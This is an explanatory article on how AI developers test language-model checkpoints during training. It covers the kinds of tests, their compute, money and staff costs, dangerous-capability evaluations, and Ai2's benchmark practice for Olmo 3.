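# Testing what AI models can do while they are still in training: practice, cost and standards

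## Training stages, checkpoints and the tests run on them

Capability testing during training measures what an AI model can do before its developer has finished training it. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are neural networks that read a text and predict how it continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. A large run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times. Every so often the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints are usually used to restart a run that has crashed, but each one is also a complete model, and anyone who has a copy can put questions to it while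 the run continues. A checkpoint test is any test of what a checkpoint can do that is run before training ends.

Developers do some of these tests constantly and others hardly at all. How often they do each one affects how well they can correct a training run that is going wrong, and how early anyone learns that a model has acquired a dangerous ability.

### From raw text to finished model

Models are trained in stages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has published an unusually full record of how it trained two models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Ai2 first pre-trained the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, to predict the next token in about 5.5 trillion tokens of crawled text, academic papers and similar material. Midtraining followed, on mixes of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question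 answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning included. A short further stage trained the model to handle documents of up to about 65,000 tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in holding a conversation or following instructions.

Post-training supplies that practice. Ai2 began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The second stage was preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days. Ai2 also released its intermediate checkpoints, which is why several outside experiments on checkpoint tests use Olmo models.

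Researchers and developers define midtraining differently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as any intermediate phase between pre-training and post-training, usually on more specialised data, and notes that the term "lacks a standard definition". *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a distinct stage with a formal definition. OpenAI uses the term broadly, and one of its job advertisements, *Research Scientist, Mid-training*, assigns the team work "classically associated with both pre-training and post-training". According to IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*, the idea goes back to 2024, when some developers added a "cool-down" step at the end of pre-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) passes on a report that the word first appeared in an OpenAI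 job description in the middle of that year, but it is slightly older. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Blog post of April2024*, quotes the company on "domain-specific mid-training" and asks what the term means.

"Mid-training evaluation" can mean a test of what the middle stage of training achieved, or a test run during any stage of training. Checkpoint tests are mid-training evaluations in the wider sense, whether the checkpoint comes from the first week of pre-training or from halfway through reinforcement learning.

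### A ladder of measurements

The cheapest measurement is the training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each training step computes this number anyway, so developers have it at every step for almost nothing. It says little about any particular skill, though. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that hosts and trains open models, gives the example of Wikipedia: a model that trains on it reaches a lower loss than one that trains on ordinary web pages, because the text is easier to predict, and need not be any more capable.

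For skills one needs downstream tests, which set tasks that people care about, such as mathematics or coding. They come in cheap and expensive forms. A likelihood test reads off the probability that the model gives to fixed answers, without having it write anything. In a generative test the model writes its answer token by token. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, illustrate the difference with an invented example, the question "What is gravity?":

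| Scoring method | What happens | Passes through the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | The model reads "Downward force on objects." after the question | 1 | log 0.9 |
| Choice between fixed answers | The model reads that answer, then a wrong one, "What makes the sun rise." | 2 | log 0.9 against log 0.1, so the right answer wins |
| Free answer | The model writes "Downward", "force", "on", "objects." and a stop signal | 5 | A sentence to compare with the reference answer |

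The top row applies the training loss to a single answer (−log 0.9 is about 0.11). It ignores wrong answers to which the model might assign a higher probability, while the choice between answers takes them into account. Both rows are likelihood tests. Scoring K options takes K passes. Writing an answer of T tokens takes T passes, which have to run one after another because each token depends on those before it. The definition of gravity takes only five passes, but a worked solution to a mathematics problem can take hundreds or thousands.

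Even a likelihood test can mislead if its format does not suit the checkpoint. Hugging Face distinguishes two formats. One lists the answer options in the question, each with a letter, and the other leaves them out and compares how probable each answer is as a continuation. Models do badly on the lettered format early in training, so it may understate an early checkpoint's knowledge. Hugging Face used the unlettered format for its small trial runs and added the lettered one in the main run, where it becomes more informative.

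In an agentic test, the model works through many steps using tools such as a shell or a browser. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes the model reading files, running commands, calling tools and changing its approach when something fails. A single task can take dozens of steps, each with at least one call to the model. In one such test, SWE-bench Verified, the model has to repair faults in real software repositories.

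A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tests for abilities that could enable severe harm, for example in biology or cyberattack. It may include any of the formats above, but it is distinguished by elicitation, the prompting, fine-tuning and tooling that testers use to get a model's best performance. Testers may train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, fine-tune it for the task, or give it better tools, because an attacker who stole the weights could do the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, warns that evaluations without such effort may badly underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, regards the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on those abilities.

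The most demanding tests are studies with human participants, which more computing power cannot speed up. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how people perform a task with and without the model's help. METR cites Anthropic's uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which examined how much the model helped novices with biological work.

### Which tests are rare

Besides tracking the loss, developers commonly run benchmarks that take little compute. Hugging Face built multiple-choice tests into its main run. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), an open recipe for midtraining, includes an ongoing check of general knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense to catch a decline in any of them. Ai2 wrote a benchmark suite to guide decisions during pre-training and midtraining.

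Developers run generative tests less often. Hangya and colleagues state that repeated generative testing during training is so costly that developers often neglect it. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* that a benchmark that takes tens of hours is useless for close monitoring, because the model has trained further by the time the score arrives. Hugging Face did test its three-billion-weight trial models on school mathematics problems and short programming tasks, but dropped both for the one-billion-weight models.

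In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that agentic tests are "used almost exclusively after post-training". One reason is cost. Another is that the scaffold, the software that carries commands and results between a model and its tools, assumes that the model follows instructions and keeps to a chat format. A base model in such a scaffold often produces malformed commands or loses track of the task. A developer could fine-tune every checkpoint before testing it, but this adds expense and changes the model being tested.

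Most researchers have therefore used substitutes. *APTBench* (2025) turns successful agent runs into multiple-choice and completion questions that a base model can handle. Other teams measure how probable a base model finds a body of code or a recorded agent run. These tests are quick, but they cannot show whether the model itself would look in the right file, test its fix or give up. For the open midtraining recipe, researchers scored checkpoints on the decisive turns of recorded runs. The scores improved with midtraining but did not track the eventual results closely enough to guide decisions. For those decisions, the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints on 33 or 100 billion tokens before running the agentic tests.

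Qin and colleagues got around the mechanical obstacle by laying out the agent's work as a document, which the base model continues as it would any other text. The document opens with a few steps from another model's attempt at the same task. The software gives the model one hint if it submits its work without changing anything, and one if it repeats itself. They used SWE-bench Verified to test nine checkpoints from five stages of an in-house model's training. The share of faults that the model repaired in a single attempt rose from 10.15% at the end of the second stage to 27.30% at the end of the third, then more slowly to 29.95% and 30.65%. The test also showed differences between checkpoints that scored almost the same on the team's conventional benchmarks.

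The third stage introduced recorded agent-like work and longer documents at the same time, so it is unclear which of them caused the jump. The borrowed opening steps also give the model some help, so the percentages are better for comparing checkpoints than for judging absolute skill. Still, a developer who had waited until after post-training to test the model would not have known at which stage the gain came.

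Testing practice inside the closed developers is much harder to establish. Nine of the twelve safety policies that METR compared address the timing of evaluations, often vaguely. Amazon promises them "on an ongoing basis, including during training", wording that doesn't specify how often or how much it will test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests for catastrophic risks on several training snapshots, some with safety training and some with the safeguards removed. Both descriptions suggest models already in post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduces its results as "pre-deployment evaluations". *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's update ahead of the release of its flagship model, left the details of its testing to the document that accompanies the launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing outside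 assessors within the companies because some risks depend on internal systems and practices that need deeper scrutiny.

There is thus good evidence that agentic tests before post-training are rare in published research. The evidence for closed companies is weak, because it is largely that they don't report such tests, and a company may run tests every week without mentioning them. Anthropic, at least, runs dangerous-capability evaluations before training has ended, but outsiders mostly cannot tell how often, on how early a checkpoint or with how much elicitation.

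### Steering, forecasting and warning

How much the gap matters depends on what a checkpoint test is for. Engineers use some tests to steer the run. If scores in one subject fall, they can change the mixture of training data, as Liu, Lun and colleagues describe. OpenEvals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a practitioners' guide, recommends fast benchmarks that model builders can run repeatedly. For such tests, speed matters most and absolute accuracy hardly matters. A test that scores every checkpoint ten points too high is still useful if it ranks two data mixtures correctly and the difference between them exceeds checkpoint noise, the variation between neighbouring checkpoints that reflects no lasting change in ability.

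A test used to forecast the finished model's performance can take longer to give a result, but its score has to keep its relation to later performance through training stages the checkpoint has not yet undergone. The *E2LM Competition*, hosted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked entrants for tests that pick up a signal in small models within the first 200 billion tokens and rank models consistently at one trillion. Forecasting performance after post-training is harder, as the disappointing scores on recorded agent runs showed. Qin and colleagues had more success, as their ranking of base models held when they gave each model the same light fine-tuning. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing between models, though it does not forecast any one model's final score.

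The remaining purpose is to warn of danger before training or internal use goes further. METR notes that merely possessing a model with hazardous abilities can pose a risk if thieves can steal its weights, and that evaluations can inform decisions about internal as well as external deployment. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for capabilities at its highest level, "Critical", regardless of release plans. Evaluations that start with the release candidate are too late to show when those safeguards are needed during development.

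A warning test must above all avoid false reassurance, which affects the choice of metric. In the experiments of Qin and colleagues, one base model, Qwen3-30B, repaired 7.38% of the software faults on an average single attempt, 24.20% at least once in eight attempts, and none in all eight. The single-attempt rate is a sensible guide for an engineer steering a training run, but the eight-attempt rate better reflects the danger when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Elicitation also affects the results. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 21.85% to 32.95% when the researchers changed the scaffold but kept the same weights.

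Full elicitation on every checkpoint would be wasteful while a model is clearly far from being dangerous. A test that takes less work is enough during that period, provided that it gives a warning well before the model reaches the real threshold and that the full evaluation is ready when the warning comes. A trigger point is an event or quantity, fixed in advance, at which a test must take place. It may be a date, the end of a training stage, or an amount of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data so that runs from different years can be compared.

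## What tests cost beside the training run

Each additional test during training uses computing power, and the more demanding tests also occupy specialists for days or weeks. The computing power is easier to estimate than the specialists' time, because testing and training involve largely the same arithmetic.

### Computing as a share of the run

By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per weight for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. Testing needs nothing more. In training, the program also has to work out how to adjust every weight, which takes about four further operations per weight and token. For a model with N weights and D training tokens,

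training cost ≈ 6ND.

If the developer tests k checkpoints on T tokens each, counting the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes,

testing cost ≈ 2NkT.

Testing therefore takes kT/(3D) as much compute as the training run. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model increases the compute for training and testing in the same proportion. The ratio depends on how much text the tests involve compared with the training data.

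Suppose that D is 6 trillion, slightly more than Ai2 used to pre-train its larger Olmo 3 model, and that the developer tests 100 checkpoints. A question-and-answer benchmark with 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each uses 10 million tokens per checkpoint. Running it on all 100 checkpoints takes about 0.006% as much compute as the training run. An agentic benchmark with 500 tasks of a million tokens each uses 500 million tokens per checkpoint, which brings the total for all 100 to about 0.3%. To reach 1%, the developer would have to put 1.8 billion tokens through every checkpoint.

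A million tokens per task is a realistic figure. In OpenAI's MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 data-science competitions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens on the benchmark, nearly two million per competition.

The formula changes for reinforcement learning, where most of the text comes from the model's own attempts at problems. Each token takes about 2N operations to write and another 6N to learn from, so the tests use roughly kT/(4D) as much compute as that stage, where D is now the number of tokens the model writes during it. D may be much smaller than in pre-training. If it is 100 billion, the same 100 agentic tests use 12.5% as much compute as the stage, and the developer has good reason to test fewer checkpoints. The grader already scores every attempt, which provides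 one measurement without extra compute, but those scores cover only the problems used for training.

### What the formula leaves out

Real tests take more computing time than the operation count suggests, mainly because they use the hardware inefficiently. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which describes Stanford University's HELM benchmark suite, gives figures for estimating the difference. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, processed 581 million tokens in the suite and took 4,200 GPU-hours. (A GPU is the type of processor these models train and run on, and a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU.) The rule of thumb puts the work at about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. BLOOM ran on Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which can each perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, so the test used about 4% of the hardware's capacity.

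Training uses much more of a GPU's capacity. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports 72,300 hours on the same type of GPU to train a model with 12 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, or about 27% of capacity. In these two cases, testing takes about six times as much GPU time relative to training as the formula implies. The main reason is that a model writes its answers one token at a time, and the GPU has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. Answers generated together can share each fetch, but training still keeps the GPU far busier because it processes whole documents in parallel.

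During a test, the GPU can also spend time doing nothing useful. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports timings for a checkpoint tested on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Preparations such as loading the model took over a minute, or 29.5% of the test's duration. At the end, the GPU sat idle for 42 seconds, another 19%, while other processors checked the answers. The model was answering questions for only about half the time. For some benchmarks, checking takes up to 30 minutes. Running several benchmarks in one job means loading the model only once, and machines without GPUs can do the checking.

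Agentic tests require extra computation. The rule of thumb omits most of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. If a model has 32 billion weights in 64 layers of width 5,120, and every layer covers the whole text, relating one new token to 65,000 earlier ones takes about 85 billion operations, on top of the 64 billion in the rule. The scaffold can add more computation. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the full record is 100,000 tokens long. The model processes each token once if the software keeps its intermediate results, but if the software discards them, the model has to reread the record at every step, processing 2.55 million tokens in all.

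The agent also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands without damaging anything else. While a command runs, the GPUs that hold the model are idle unless they have other tasks to process. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate 20 research papers, Hugging Face counts 12 hours on a separate GPU for each attempt.

Grading answers can take more compute than producing them. *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well models infer people's interests from their online activity, uses a model with 70 billion weights as the judge. A model with 8 billion weights took 54 GPU-hours to produce its answers, and judging them took 108. The formula doesn't account for this, because the judge's size doesn't depend on N.

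### When testing costs more than training

In 2022, running HELM, a broad question-and-answer benchmark, took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours for each open model and cost up to $10,926 for each commercial one. The cheapest commercial model to test with the normal set of queries cost $168. Hugging Face gives a lower figure of $85, but that was for a code-writing model that received about 60,000 queries, a tenth of the usual number.

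Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, restated the upper end as more than $10,000 or 4,000 GPU-hours for one model. They added that the costs "may even surpass those of pretraining" when developers test checkpoints. Hugging Face presents this remark as the result of an analysis of the Pythia models and concludes that testing becomes the largest computing expense for small models. In the paper, however, the remark is half a sentence in the introduction, with a citation to Biderman and colleagues but no calculation or mention of small models.

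The claim can still be checked, because Biderman and colleagues published their training times. The Pythia models have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens and has 154 saved checkpoints. Running HELM on GPT-NeoX, an earlier model with 20 billion weights, took 540 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing 154 checkpoints would take 83,160 GPU-hours, more than the 72,300 needed to train the largest Pythia model. This overstates the time testing would take, because GPT-NeoX is larger and ran partly on slower consumer GPUs. Adjusting for size alone reduces the total to about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 69% of the training run, compared with the 10% the formula gives.

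So the claim is plausible if someone runs a suite as heavy as HELM on every checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues used eight common benchmarks instead. How long a test may take before testing all 154 checkpoints costs as much as training depends strongly on the size of the model:

| Weights in the Pythia model | GPU-hours to train it | Break-even GPU-hours per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | 3.3 |
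| 410 million | 2,540 | 16 |
| 1 billion | 4,830 | 31 |
| 2.8 billion | 14,240 | 92 |
| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | 218 |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | 469 |

A smaller model answers faster, which is why size makes no difference in the formula, but the time spent checking answers and the cost of a separate judge do not shrink with the model. If seven benchmarks each left the GPU idle for half an hour, the idle time alone would exceed the limit for the smallest Pythia model.

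Current mathematics tests require much longer answers than HELM did. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports a trial in which 20 models attempted 120 competition problems 80 times each. The average attempt took 15,434 tokens, and the whole trial used 7,445 GPU-hours. Each model used an average of 4.7 GPU-hours per round of 120 problems, or 372 for all 80 rounds. If a model with 1 billion weights took as long as the average model in the trial, someone training it on Pythia's scale could feasibly run one round at every checkpoint, which would add about 15% to the GPU-hours used for training. Running 80 rounds at every checkpoint would take nearly 12 times as many GPU-hours as the training.

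Large developers now train on far more text, so testing takes less computing relative to the training run. With 6 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion, the formula's figure for running HELM on 154 checkpoints falls from 10% to 0.5%. Allowing for the sixfold difference in hardware use raises it to about 3%, and testing only 20 checkpoints would reduce that to about 0.4%. The computing required is therefore a good explanation of why researchers with small models neglect generative tests, as Hangya and colleagues report, but a poor explanation of why a company that trains on trillions of tokens would do so.

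### The price of an agentic test

The best public prices for agentic tests come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs different agents under the same conditions and records what they cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 attempts at tasks, by nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the prices of individual runs, where a run takes one agent through one whole benchmark:

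| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median price per run | Highest price per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (reduced set) | Repairs software faults | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published research results | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need tools and web searches | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
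| SciCode | Writes scientific programs | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |

Running one agent through all seven costs about $800 at median prices and $7,600 at the highest. These figures are fees for using models, mostly from 2025, over the internet. The fees vary widely. Hugging Face compares Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million tokens read, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 10 cents. The scaffold also affects the cost, and spending more does not reliably produce a better result. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

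At median prices, running all seven benchmarks on 100 checkpoints would cost about $79,000. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million. The tests would therefore cost 0.16% as much as a $50 million run, which is the same order of magnitude as the formula's 0.3%. At the highest prices, they would cost about 1.5% as much. A developer would presumably pay less, because it pays for its own computing rather than the advertised fee.

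Repeating tests raises the cost. The leaderboard generally runs each agent once per benchmark, but an agent that succeeds at a task on one run may fail at it on the next. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would have raised the leaderboard's total from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs at each of the 100 checkpoints would cost about $630,000 at median prices. University groups can't afford these sums, and Hugging Face notes that a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

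Agentic tests are also harder to shorten than question-and-answer tests. Perlitz and colleagues found that models kept nearly the same ranking on HELM when the test used a hundredth of the computing or less. Ndzomga's method for agentic benchmarks keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. The shortened test predicts agents' ranking much better than their scores, so it is better suited to comparing checkpoints than to deciding whether one has crossed a fixed threshold.

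Developers of large models hardly ever run agentic tests before post-training, probably because existing scaffolds do not work with base models and someone has to build and check an alternative. Qin and colleagues had to overcome this problem in their experiment. The tests need too little compute for that to be the reason. Testing nine checkpoints, the number Qin and colleagues tested, on 500 million tokens each would take 0.025% of the compute for a training run on 6 trillion tokens, or about 0.15% with the sixfold allowance for poor hardware use.

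### Days, weeks and people

A test can use little compute and still finish too late to be useful, as Liu, Lun and colleagues complained. More hardware largely solves this problem for question-and-answer tests, because the questions are independent and can be run at the same time. A test that needs 40 GPU-hours takes 40 hours on one GPU and little more than an hour on 40. A company training on thousands of GPUs can spare 40, though a small research group may not have them.

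An agentic test takes at least as long as its longest task. This is usually short, but some tests of whether a model can do AI research have the agent train other models, which takes much longer. METR's RE-Bench allows up to eight hours for each of its seven tasks, and MLE-bench allows 24 hours for each competition. A developer can run all the tasks in parallel and have results the next day. That delay is acceptable for a monthly test but awkward for one repeated at every checkpoint.

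Tests that rely on people take longer than automated ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, estimates that companies can check a new model for dangerous capabilities "within days" by comparing it with an earlier model, mostly on automated benchmarks. The Forum considers this sufficient for models that are well behind the leading ones or only slightly better than their predecessors.

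For a model near a threshold of concern, developers may need what the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. It tests for a specific ability whose absence currently stops people from causing severe harm, such as practical laboratory skill for biological weapons. The assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, and longer if early results are worrying. Testers may run automated and then manual tests, analyse the results, consult outside experts and go back to improve the elicitation.

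These times matter much more than the computing bill. At two weeks each, assessing 100 checkpoints one after another would occupy a team for nearly four years. Olmo 3 took 56 days to train, enough time for four such assessments, and each result would arrive after training had moved on by a quarter of the schedule. The developer could pause training to wait for the result, but that is expensive. If a $50 million run lasts 100 days, it uses $500,000 of computing a day, so a two-week pause would waste $7 million unless the GPUs had other work. That is almost 90 times the $79,000 it costs to run the agentic benchmarks on 100 checkpoints.

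Some developers are therefore trying to keep the results of one assessment valid for longer. According to the Forum, they assess a checkpoint close to the final model and use automated measurements to confirm that later training has not changed the model too much. The Forum warns that these techniques are not yet reliable, and says that developers make cautious assumptions about how much capabilities may grow between checkpoints.

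Human studies are the most expensive tests. The organisers of an uplift trial on biological risk have to recruit novices, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, supervise their attempts at a safe stand-in for a dangerous procedure, and find experts to confirm that the task is realistic. The Forum describes such studies as "extremely resource intensive". It doesn't give typical staff numbers or durations, but the number of participants depends on the size of the effect the organisers want to detect.

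Let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

participants. If the model doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, n is about 80, so the trial needs 160 people. If it raises the rate only from 20% to 30%, the trial needs about 580. Suppose that each person takes part for 20 hours and that an hour costs $50 with supervision. The smaller trial then costs $160,000 and the larger one $580,000, before any laboratory expenses, and either pays for a verdict on a single checkpoint. The hourly rate is only an assumption, but no plausible rate would make a trial at every checkpoint affordable. Nor could the organisers simply shorten the sessions, because a procedure that takes a novice several days in reality also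 takes several days in the trial.

The Forum doubts that these studies are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It suggests running them periodically to measure how much help the current generation of models gives, and using the results to interpret cheaper tests. A developer could run a trial on a finished model, record that model's scores on automated biology tests, and look more closely at any later checkpoint that reaches those scores. This works only if the scores rise with the help novices actually get, which a trial on one model cannot establish.

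## How Ai2 tests the checkpoints of its Olmo models

Ai2 tested Olmo 3 mostly by repeatedly running automated benchmarks that take little compute, and did its heavier testing between training stages. Ettinger and colleagues describe these tests in detail, including the number of attempts at each problem. Their collection for base models has 43 tasks, up from 11 for Olmo 2, and none of them are agentic. Much of their work went into deciding which differences between scores to believe, a problem that any developer who tests checkpoints will face.

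### A different suite for each stage

A test that separates good models is often useless for weak ones, which all score at the level of guessing. Ai2 therefore changed its tests as the models improved:

| Stage | What Ai2 tested | Main tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main run | Trial models with up to 1 billion weights | "Easy" suite: how probable the model finds correct answers | Mixture of pre-training data |
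| Pre-training | Checkpoints of the main run | "Main" suite: multiple choice, short answers, mathematics, code | Whether the run is progressing |
| Midtraining | Trial runs on candidate data | Main suite, then the post-training suite after brief fine-tuning | Which data to include, and which checkpoints to merge |
| Long documents | Trial runs and final checkpoints | RULER, a set of artificial search and counting tasks in long texts | Share of long documents, length of the stage |
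| Post-training | Candidates from each stage | Mathematics, reasoning, code, instruction following, knowledge, chat | Learning rate, choice of checkpoint |

The Easy suite consists of likelihood tests. It measures bits per byte,

BPB = −log₂ p(correct answer | question) / (length of the answer in bytes).

If a model gives a probability of 1/1,024 to an answer of 20 bytes, the result is 10 bits divided by 20 bytes, or 0.5. Lower is better. For mathematics and code, the answer is a complete worked solution, usually written by a person. The measure improves smoothly even in models with 190 million weights, which can solve hardly any problems themselves.

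This let Ai2 choose its pre-training data using very small models. It trained models with 30 million weights on 3 billion tokens each, varying the mixture of data. It used about five models for every category of data, or about 120 for the 24 topics into which it had sorted its web pages. Ai2 then fitted a regression for each task to predict the score of any other mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. That mixture contained far more science, technology and software development than the web does. Tests on models with 1 billion weights confirmed the choice. The new mixture improved their scores by 0.056 bits per byte on average, and only 13 of 54 tasks got worse, none by more than 0.035.

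Ai2 set a time limit for the generative tests in the Main suite. It allowed as many attempts at each problem as would let an older model with 7 billion weights finish each task on one GPU in under 30 minutes. That came to 32 attempts at each short programming problem in HumanEval and eight at each school mathematics problem in GSM8K. Over the whole project, Ai2's systems ran and graded 17.2 million pieces of code. The team that trains Bielik, a family of Polish language models, runs its tests on separate nodes (servers with their own GPUs), which leaves the training nodes free.

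Repeated attempts allow two scores to come out of one test. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts at a problem succeed, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that solves a problem in four of 32 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@16 of about 95%. Ettinger and colleagues used k = 16 where they had enough attempts, because their reinforcement learning also samples answers in groups, and they had observed that pass@k at the group's size is a rough ceiling on what that stage can add. A base model with a low pass@1 but a high pass@16 already finds the right answers sometimes, and training can make it find them more often.

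Ai2 also set four benchmarks aside until release, because a developer who makes hundreds of decisions using the same tests may produce a model that is good mainly at those tests. A comparison with Marin, another fully open model with 32 billion weights, suggests that this concern was reasonable. Olmo 3 leads Marin by 12.6 points on the mathematics tests used in development but by only 2.9 on the held-back mathematics test. In code, the lead shrinks from 8.9 points to 4.5. We would expect these smaller leads if part of Olmo 3's improvement were specific to the development tests, but they could have another cause, because the held-back tests differ in difficulty.

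### Signal and noise

Ai2 had to choose which benchmarks deserved a place in the suite at all. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, supplied the method. They define the signal of a benchmark as the spread of scores across a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute,

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score,

and its noise as the variation between the last n checkpoints of one run,

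noise = standard deviation of the n scores / their mean.

Suppose ten comparable models score between 60% and 72% on a benchmark, with a mean of 66%, and the last checkpoints of one run also average 66%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The signal is 0.18, the noise is 0.009, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. If the ten models had scored between 64% and 67%, the ratio would be only 5, and a change in score could easily be checkpoint noise.

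The noise is large enough to matter. One model with 1 billion weights varied by 1.7 points on the science questions of ARC Challenge over its last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues also trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the last checkpoints of a run also varied more across these models (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Saved checkpoints therefore give a fair indication of how much chance affects a score, without repeating the run.

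To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio was useful, the researchers took models trained on 25 different bodies of text and measured how often the small models ranked two of the texts in the same order as models with 1 billion weights. They call this share decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. Across benchmarks, the ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone accounted for little. A measure of benchmark quality has to include both because a benchmark with hardly any noise is still useless if every model gets the same score.

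The comparison also shows why Ai2 relies on bits per byte. When the MATH benchmark was scored on final answers, as is usual, its ratio was 1.9, and models with 150 million weights predicted the order of the larger ones 51% of the time, no better than chance. Scoring the same problems in bits per byte raised the ratio to 88.6 and decision accuracy to 90%. On GSM8K, decision accuracy rose from 46% to 77%. The change is less reliable for forecasting a larger model's actual score. It reduced the error on 73% of benchmarks, but on the reading test SQuAD the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

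For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues measured noise on the final 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and signal on ten outside base models trained with roughly the same compute, about 4 × 10²³ operations. As a result, they replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full question sets wherever these existed. They also dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and favouring the rarer one. If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a model can score 60% by always answering "yes" or 40% by always answering "no", without understanding the questions in either case. Adding questions would not fix this, because BoolQ's statistical error for any one checkpoint is already low and the problem appears only when several checkpoints are compared.

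Ai2 repeated the analysis for midtraining with checkpoints from five preliminary runs. Scores were noisy on CruxEval, in which the model predicts what a piece of code will output or what input it received. Ai2 kept the test because nothing else in the suite measured that skill, but left it out of the average for code, where its noise would have hidden changes in the other tests' scores.

A developer can also reduce noise by averaging the scores of several checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues did this for the final checkpoints of both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. The 25 texts form 300 pairs, so this gain of 2.4 points means about seven more pairs in the right order. Of the 16 individual knowledge tests for which they print results, ten improved and five got slightly worse. Averaging helped more consistently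 in comparisons of unfinished runs, where the aim is to predict whether the model now ahead will still be ahead at the end. A running average that gives recent checkpoints more weight predicted this better than the latest score at almost every point in training. Most developers test several checkpoints anyway, so they can average the scores without running more tests.

Removing questions sometimes helped too. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, using only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than using all 57. Heineman and colleagues suspected that low ratios were a sign of faulty questions, and found that 10 of the 20 subjects with many known errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be there by chance.

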